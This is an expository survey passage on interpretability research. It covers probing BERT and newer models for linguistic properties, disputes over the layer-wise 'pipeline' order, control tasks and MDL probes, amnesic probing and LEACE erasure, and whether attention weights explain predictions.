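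The labels in these traces come from a series of separately trained probes, so a change in label shows that a probe could extract a different answer, not that BERT revised an earlier decision. The role probe's early success also doesn't show that the later change in the entity label depended on role information. For example, attention could have brought the word "playoffs" to "toronto" at layer 5, and that alone might suggest a team.

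### Late, or only spread out?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, dispute the claim, beginning with the pipeline's history. The pioneers of machine translation distinguished stages of analysis but tried to carry ambiguities forward through each stage instead of settling them early. The strict pipeline became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and researchers almost immediately began calling it a convenient abstraction.

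Their statistical objections matter more. They numbered the eight tasks in pipeline order and calculated how closely each measure followed that order. The correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer, which is very strong, but only 0.32 for the center of gravity, which could easily be due to chance with only eight tasks.

They then argued that the expected layer is not really a measure of depth, because a high value can mean either that the gains come late or that they are spread thinly over the whole network. Suppose that a task gains 10 points at layer 1 and 1 point at each of layers 2 to 24. Its expected layer is $(10+299)/33$, or about 9.4, the same as for relations in the table, although layer 1 contributes ten times as much as any other layer. In BERT-large, the largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. Niu and colleagues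 concluded that the three most semantic tasks cannot be localized. Harder tasks might also show more scattered gains, and difficulty and spread were closely correlated across the eight tasks (0.88, ignoring the sign). The apparent order from syntax to meaning could therefore partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

Some gains are also negative, because a probe sometimes does worse when given an extra layer. The extra layer cannot have removed any information, since the probe still has all the earlier ones. Tenney and colleagues attributed these drops to distracting features that lead the probe to overfit. With negative gains, the expected layer is no longer a true average. For example, gains of 10, 5 and −3 at layers 1, 2 and 3 give an expected layer of 0.92, which is below the first layer. Niu and colleagues add that layer numbers are ranks, and that averaging them is a statistical mistake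 because the step from layer 1 to layer 2 may not be comparable to the step from 23 to 24.

As an alternative, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by size of gain and compared this ranking with depth. For every task, the larger gains tended to come earlier. This tendency was strongest for part of speech and weakest for relations, and the absolute correlation between its strength and the pipeline order was still 0.79. The tasks do differ, then, but they think the difference is equally consistent with a network that handles surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel throughout its layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

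Niu and colleagues also reanalyzed another group's 2019 probes, which had led to the widely repeated summary that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Those probes covered ten tasks on BERT-base. The probes for all three syntactic tasks were most accurate between layers 6 and 9, but so were the probes for four of the five tasks labeled semantic. For example, the number of the subject and the depth of the syntax tree were both easiest to recover at layer 6. Only surface properties, such as sentence length, were clearly separate as a group. The differences between layers could also be tiny. Accuracy on tense differed by 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. The labels are debatable too, since subject number and tense are arguably matters of syntax. A reviewer of the paper made this point, and Niu and colleagues agreed.

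### One order for every sentence?

The mixing weights used to compute the center of gravity are the same for every sentence. Niu and colleagues built a probe, GridLoc, that chooses these weights separately for each sentence. It learns which tokens to attend to within each layer, and then which layers to attend to. They trained it on the same ten tasks from 20 random starting points and saved the results after each of 30 passes through the data, for 600 results per task.

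Surface tasks again drew on lower layers, while syntactic and semantic tasks were almost impossible to tell apart by layer. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. This spread also depended on the random start. When the probe had to detect that two neighboring words had been swapped, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers from one start and 0.8 from another. The choice of token was much more stable. To find whether the subject was singular or plural, for example, the probe attended to the subject noun, usually in every layer.

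Tree depth was the exception. For this task, the probe attended to prepositions mostly around layer 3 and to nouns around layer 7, although both are parts of speech and so belong to the same stage of the pipeline.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found a more systematic reason for the order to vary. They measured each example's context length, the distance from the start of its earliest span to the end of its latest. For entities this is the length of the name, usually a few tokens, while for dependencies it is the distance between two linked words, which can be long. They reproduced the original results on BERT-base, but the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose when they included longer examples.

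Differences in example length can reverse a comparison between two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 and entities 4 in short examples, and 6 and 7 in long ones. Dependencies come first at both lengths, but if the test set has mostly long dependencies and short entities, dependencies will average near 6 and entities near 4, so dependencies will seem to come later. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Slobodkin and colleagues found it in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths, but dependencies of nine or more tokens had a higher one than entities of three to five.

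By changing the mix of context lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks, including one with relations before entities and coreference before proto-roles. The data still rule out about 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings. Some pairs of tasks kept their order whatever the lengths, while others were easy to swap. The researchers recommend comparing tasks at equal lengths. Doing so changed the gap between two tasks by as much as 1.24 layers, a large shift in a 12-layer model.

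Their result suggests that part of the pipeline may arise because combining information from distant words takes more layers than combining it from neighboring words, whether the task is syntactic or semantic. Coreference usually involves distant words and part-of-speech tagging rarely does, so coreference would come later even in a model with no division between syntax and meaning.

### The order in newer models

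All of this work concerned BERT. Li and Subramani, whose probes for word forms appeared in the previous section, also looked for the pipeline in newer models. The October 2025 version of their paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, applied both of the 2019 measures to their 25 models on eight English tasks. They found the same broad order in old and new models, with parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later.

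The finding extends the pattern to GPT-type models trained on far more text. The earlier criticism still applies, because the same measures would tend to produce the same order in any model where semantic tasks are harder or involve more distant words. Li and Subramani's July 2026 version focuses on two simpler properties, and its abstract no longer mentions the pipeline.

Those properties are inflection and lexical identity (for "walked", past tense and the dictionary word "walk"). Both belong to the first stages of a classical pipeline, but the accuracy of linear probes for them changes quite differently with depth. The table gives this accuracy on English text, in percent.

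| Model | Inflection: start | Middle | End | Dictionary word: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 92.9 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 |

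Inflection is easy to recover at every depth. The probe is already right more than 90% of the time at the start, so no layer stands out as the one where the model computes inflection. Lexical identity is easiest to recover near the start and then fades, though much less in Llama and Qwen than in BERT or DeBERTa. An early version of the paper described lexical identity as becoming nonlinear in deep layers, because probes with a hidden layer recovered more of it there than linear probes did. Further tests suggested that the probes with a hidden layer were often memorizing words, and the published version describes the information as weakening.

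Training has a similar effect. In OLMo-2-7B, linear probes became less accurate at identifying the dictionary word as training went on, while their accuracy on inflection hardly changed. Li and Subramani suggest that models lose lexical identity in exchange for compact activations that help with prediction. That makes sense for a GPT-type model, which has to predict the next word at each token and has less and less use for the current one. A classical pipeline has no such loss, because its later stages add labels without erasing the words.

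### From an order of decoding to an order of computing

If a simple probe can recover a property at layer 5, the model has mostly extracted it by then, but this gives only the latest point at which the extraction could have happened. The information may have been present earlier in a form the probe could not recover, or at a token outside the probe's spans. In the "toronto" sentence, for example, BERT might encode at "playoffs" that the topic is sport well before attention moves this information to "toronto", and the entity probe would detect it only after the move.

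Niu and colleagues, discussing earlier criticism of probing, note that a network cannot add information about a sentence by processing it, but can only make some of that information easier to extract. Probing therefore shows the order in which properties become easy for a particular kind of probe to extract, and a more powerful probe might find a different order.

The order in which properties become decodable does not show that one step depends on another. Part of speech becomes decodable before coreference, but BERT might resolve "he" to John without using the fact that "he" is a pronoun. Two parallel processes, one needing three layers and the other nine, would produce the same order as a pipeline in which the second step builds on the first.

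Work on how newer models use their depth also gives some reason to doubt the pipeline account. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined whether later layers combine earlier results into more complex ones. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models, layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first, and skipping one of them had a much smaller effect on later computation. Deeper models also seemed to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds of steps. These findings count against the idea that each further layer brings a higher level of linguistic analysis, though they don't rule out a pipeline in the first half of a network, where most of the expected layers in BERT-large fall.

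An experimenter could test whether BERT works as a pipeline by removing the result of an earlier step and checking whether a later one changes. If BERT represents "toronto" as a team because it has already computed the word's semantic role, then removing the information about that role at layer 3 should lead the entity probe to label the word as a city.

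## Does a model use what a probe finds?

Researchers have run removal experiments of this kind, usually to test whether BERT needs a property to predict words. The experiments grew out of an old objection to probing. A high score may only mean that the probe learned the task from its labeled examples, and even if the information is in the activations, the model may never use it.

### Random labels

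A probe that correctly labels "cabinet" as a noun may have found a direction in activation space that separates nouns from other words. Or it may have identified the word and memorized its label from the training data, in which case its success is little evidence that the model represents grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can do by memorizing. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag from the 45 used in the real task. Every occurrence of "cabinet" might be tagged as an adverb, for example. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

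They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, with these results in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags. But the large one can also learn almost any labeling of words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorized the real tags, but it doesn't prove that it did.

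The problem was worse for syntax. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to pick the word that each word depends on. For the control task, they randomly chose whether each vocabulary word would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

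Control tasks can also change how layers compare. A linear probe tagged words slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there. The same doubt applies to comparisons like those behind the pipeline claim.

Control tasks assume that activations cannot encode random labels, but activations do encode a word's identity, which determines its label in the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, though it had ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests.

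Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

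### Measuring the effort

The large probe needed far more capacity to learn random tags than real ones, but accuracy does not reflect this difference. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that includes the effort needed to learn the tags.

A sender who has the activations and their labels must transmit the labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have the same probe, and the probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probe that gives 45 tags equal probability needs about 5.5 bits per word, while one that gives the right tag a probability of 99% needs about 0.015 bits.

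The receiver doesn't start with the probe, however, and sending its weights would be expensive. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

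Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $x$ and $y$ are the activations and labels, $t_i$ is the number of examples sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those examples. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the labels in nearly all the later blocks take few bits to send, but they still take many if it has to memorize each word separately.

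Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. At this layer, eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had a shorter code length in all ten.

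A second coding method includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that don't shorten the code overall. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomized ELMo's weights above the embeddings, accuracy on dependency labels fell only from 94.0% to 90.3%, but the code grew from 74 to 106 kilobits.

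### No more than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of asking how much information about syntax BERT holds. They start from the standard definition of the information that a representation $R$ carries about a property $T$, such as part of speech:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before we know the representation, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a signal can increase its information about anything else. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so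 the two contain equal information about syntax. The same would be true of an untrained network that met this condition.

A perfect probe would therefore tell us about English, not BERT. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, because an imperfect probe underestimates how much information the representation contains. They criticize selectivity, which penalizes a probe for doing well on a control task. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalize memorization, which is a large part of knowing a language.

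Their own experiments show the effect of limited data, which the theorem leaves out. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. Deep probes extracted more information about part of speech from BERT than from fastText in only five of them. BERT's activations also determine which word is present, so in theory they contain at least as much of this information as fastText's vectors, but the probes could not learn to extract all of it from the data available. For dependency labels, BERT was ahead in every language, but by 12% at most.

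The usual reply is that probing measures how easy information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this is a better goal but complain that hardly anyone had defined it. Code length is a reasonable measure, since it reflects how much data or how large a probe is needed to find a pattern. Ease of extraction also affects what the model itself can use, because an attention head reads the residual stream through fixed matrices and cannot decode an arbitrarily complicated code. The raw sentence and BERT's layer 7 may contain the same information about syntax, but a later head can extract much of it from layer 7 in one step.

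### Information that a task does not need

None of this shows that a later head actually accesses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that is useless for their task. The task was natural language inference, where a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

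Researchers trained one set of networks only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks, because it never varied. They trained a second set on the same number of pairs, but of mixed tense. They then probed both sets for tense, using test words that had not appeared in the probe's training data. For one LSTM, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where chance was 50%. Results for the number of the subject and of the object were similar.

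Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, still above chance, and again did not differ between the two kinds of training.

A last experiment used strings of a's and b's instead of language. Networks learned to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, while the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the "c" and did the main task equally well, so spare capacity seems to be part of why networks retain it. These networks were LSTMs and simple sums of word vectors, not Transformers, though nothing in the result depends on the architecture.

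### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT-base's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. Their method for removing a property, iterative nullspace projection, starts with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe relies on a direction $w$ of length 1, the method deletes whatever the activation $h$ has along that direction:

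$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

With $h=(3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, deleting the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves $(0,4)$. The original probe can no longer detect the property, but a new probe may find it along another direction. The method therefore trains a new probe, deletes its directions too, and repeats until a linear probe does hardly any better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with 41 labels, each round deletes up to 41 directions.

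Deleting hundreds of directions would damage any network, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first deleted the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage, the original damage would not be evidence that BERT used the property. The second gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output step. If performance recovered, the loss of the label was enough to explain the damage.

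The table shows the results at the last layer when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time under this condition.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted (%) | Word accuracy, property deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
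| Part of speech, coarse (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find but the model does not appear to use. A probe found them about 84% of the time, but deleting them slightly improved BERT's predictions. BERT may still have used them in an earlier layer. By contrast, deleting part-of-speech information affected BERT's output far more than deleting random directions did.

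Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not predict a property's importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property was only about 0.09 in size. This is weak evidence, because raw accuracy does not account for how easy a property is to guess. The named-entity probe scores 93.5%, but guessing "not an entity" every time scores 86.1%. If we rank the probes by their margin over such guessing, the correlation with the damage rises to 0.77. The damage is also not comparable across properties, because removing one property takes out 22 directions and removing another takes out 738. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence than the correlation, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that decodable information need not be used.

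Hiding the word with a mask token brings the experiment closer to BERT's training. In this setting, BERT predicted 57% of words correctly. Deleting coarse part of speech reduced this to 33%, while deleting random directions reduced it only to 55%. The loss was concentrated in grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". For dependency labels, the method deleted 820 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions. This removed all the information in the activations, and accuracy was equally low in the random control.

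The pipeline in the previous section puts part of speech near the bottom, but deleting part of speech from earlier layers gave a different result. With the word visible, probes could recover part of speech from every layer, but removing it hurt performance most at layer 11, where the model scored 41 points lower than with the random control. Later layers could restore much of what the method removed. After a deletion in one of the first seven layers, a probe on a later layer lost only 6 to 13 points. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers can rebuild the property from whatever else remains.

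### Erasing less

If the method deletes most of the space, the damage is hard to attribute to the loss of the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties, and for two of them random deletions did more harm than the targeted ones. With fine part of speech deleted, BERT still got 14.6% of words right, compared with 4.9% after the same number of random deletions. By Elazar and colleagues' standard, such a result is not evidence that the model uses the property.

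Two newer methods delete far less. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other words to the average for words with that label. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, based on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual training losses, if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. Equal averages are sufficient because the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average, so no linear score can differ between groups on average.

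LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation. $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the activation removes the correlated part. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360.

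Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that both methods passed both controls. The table shows BERT's word accuracy in percent, which was 94.1% before any deletions. The figures in brackets show its accuracy after the same number of random deletions.

| Deleted property | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
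| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

BERT does seem to depend on all three properties, but much less than the 2020 figures suggested. Removing dependency labels lowers its score by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the 2020 figures.

Because LEACE disturbs the rest of the representation so little, an experimenter can apply it at every layer in turn, which stops later layers from rebuilding the property in linear form. The *LEACE* experiments did this for part of speech in GPT-type models. LLaMA 7B's average loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Predicting from token frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.90. This is good evidence that LLaMA relies on linearly encoded part of speech, or on something closely correlated with it. The size of the effect is less certain, because a rival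 eraser raised the loss to 3.24, and with LEACE three of the four Pythia models did worse than the token-frequency baseline, which is more harm than removing part of speech should do.

The guarantee about linear classifiers does not extend to AUROC, the measure used for the lie detectors described earlier. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two groups with equal averages may still be separated better than chance by this measure. Suppose that three true statements score −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three false ones all score 0. Both averages are 0, but if each true statement is paired with each false one, the false statement scores higher in two thirds of the pairs. LEACE also does nothing about information that only a nonlinear probe can find.

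### Truth and planning in larger models

Researchers now ask the same question about probes for truth, errors and planning. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. Earlier work had shown that the probe's direction as a whole affects such answers, so they asked which parts of it do. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation into thousands of candidate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

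When Tiwari and colleagues deleted features that ranked high both for alignment with the probe and for influence on the answer, 13% to 27% of the answers flipped, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The comparison slightly favors the shared features, because they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. When the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Still, alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features drove the answers. Choosing features by both activity and alignment raised the share of flipped answers from 6% to 18%.

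*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model's step-by-step reasoning contains a corrupted value. Replacing that value cut the probe's rate of alarms from nearly 100% to between 32% and 39%, but the model's accuracy did not improve in proportion, and the paper claims only that the error can be decoded, not that the model uses this information. Showing that a model plans is even harder. If a probe can predict a later event in a story from the model's current activations, the model may be preparing for that event, but *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that the same information may just help the model choose the current word.

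### What a controlled probe can support

Suppose a linear probe at "cabinet" detects whether the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. The probe is unlikely to be just memorizing words, because "cabinet" does not determine the number of "keys". If it also does much better than a probe trained on the embeddings, and needs few examples, we can conclude that earlier layers have moved information about the subject's number to this token in a form that later layers could easily use. This kind of evidence may be enough for an alarm that warns people about deception, since an alarm only has to be accurate and need not detect the cause.

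To claim that BERT uses the number, we would need to show that erasing it weakens the preference for "are" over "is", that random deletions have little effect, and that restoring the label brings the preference back. Even then, BERT might depend on something correlated with number, such as whether the subject ends in "s". If erasing the number changed nothing, BERT might still be using a nonlinear copy or retrieving the number again from "keys" in a later layer. Erasure also changes the activation as a whole, so a positive result would not identify the attention head that carried the number from "keys" to "cabinet".

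## What do attention heads reveal?

Attention weights seem to show directly which head carries information from "keys" to "cabinet". A researcher can draw them as lines of different thickness between words, without training a probe that might learn the task by itself. Attention looked like an explanation even before the Transformer, when researchers added a single attention layer to LSTMs. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes a typical statement from 2016, that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models."

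### Heads that follow grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on hand-parsed *Wall Street Journal* text. It treated each head as a ready-made classifier that predicts, for each word, the other word that receives the most attention weight. The baseline for each syntactic relation was the best fixed offset, such as always choosing the next word.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
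|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "dog") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was", "seen") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Nobody had trained BERT on these relations, so the match between some heads and grammatical categories is striking. But each head covers only a small part of grammar, and even the best single head barely beats the baseline across all relations. When Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads, along with word embeddings, it found the governing word 77% of the time.

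Another head tracked coreference. For mentions such as "he" or "the company", it gave the most weight to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A simple rule-based system was right 69% of the time.

The head that links subjects to verbs, which we would need for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", is among the weaker ones, at 58.5%. It also moves information in the wrong direction. At the subject, it gives the most weight to the verb, so it moves information from "are" to "keys", but choosing the verb requires information about "keys" to reach the verb's position.

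Much of BERT's attention has nothing to do with grammar. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage. An even spread would give the two separators in a 128-token input about 1.6%. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending to the separator probably does nothing. The direct-object head attends mostly to the separator when the current word is not a noun, and from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly affect BERT's output. The separator also does not seem to collect information about the whole passage, because at the separator itself, heads give over 90% of their attention to the two separators.

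A head would need somewhere to put its attention when no token is relevant, because the softmax function always makes its weights add up to 1. In the theoretical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), heads that do not focus on the relevant token likewise have to focus on irrelevant ones.

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight can have a tiny effect if the vector is short. Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.9 and "keys" a weight of 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "keys" one of length 0.5. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues scale each weight by the length of its value vector when they draw attention patterns.

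### Does attention explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace asked whether the words with the most attention are responsible for a model's output. They mostly studied LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model computes its answer from that average. They reasoned that if attention explains the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different answer.

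Neither held consistently. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and importance was about 0.37 when they measured importance by the output's sensitivity to each word, and about 0.30 when they deleted words one at a time. For a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity was about 0.65.

To test the second expectation, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the word "waste" had received much of the attention. They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the model's output at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. Similar substitutes existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital records, where a few words strongly indicate the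 diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the output.

Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM is the cause, because its vector for each word may also contain information about all the others. The vector at "was" can encode that the reviewer called the film a waste of time, so the model can reach the same answer from either position.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substitute weights. A model computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. This gives the experimenter a lot of freedom, because an average movie review has 179 tokens and many different weightings of 179 vectors produce the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without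 being the only one.

They proposed four tests. The first replaced attention with equal weights and retrained the model. On two news datasets the score hardly fell, so these tasks did not need attention and could not settle the dispute. For movie reviews, F1 (the measure used earlier for edge probes) fell from 0.902 to 0.879. The second test trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies from run to run. It varied little for short movie-review sentences but a lot for records of patients without diabetes, so the substitute weights there are less surprising.

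In the third test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM's attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task.

In their fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed their own objection to substitute weights by training a complete second model to give the same answers as the first while attending as differently as possible. On movie reviews, the second model scored 0.906 with clearly different attention, though the difference was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should concern anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful account of a decision. But the simple network usually did poorly with attention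 weights from such models, scoring just 0.700 on movie reviews, and they took this as evidence that ordinary attention is more meaningful. Jain and Wallace's account would also predict the poor score. If the second model gets the information about "waste" from its vector at "was", then a network that receives only the word "was" cannot use the same weights.

On faithfulness alone, I think Jain and Wallace have the stronger argument, because two trained models can give the same answers with very different attention weights.

 

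The experiments used LSTMs, but the underlying problem also affects Transformers. By layer 8 of BERT, earlier heads have moved information between tokens, so a large weight on "cabinet" doesn't necessarily mean that the word "cabinet" matters. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers should use saliency methods to find out which input words matter, because these methods are designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

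### How many heads does a model need?

Removing a head gives more direct evidence of its role than examining its attention pattern does. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence. The most important heads fell into three groups. Some attended to a neighboring word, some followed a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

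They tested whether the model needed the other heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate and continuing training with a penalty on open gates. Most gates closed completely. On one English-Russian dataset, the model with only 10 of its 48 heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to score within 0.25 points. The gates on heads with a recognizable role tended to close last.

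Continued training complicates this result because the remaining heads can learn the functions of those removed. Voita and colleagues saw this happen when heads that had attended to neighboring words began to track grammar as well. Their experiment shows how few heads the task requires, but the original model may still have used the other 38.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In an English-French model, only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and in four of those cases the translations improved. Most layers also worked with a single head. The last layer of attention from decoder to encoder was an exception, and reducing it to one head lowered the model's score by more than 13 BLEU points.

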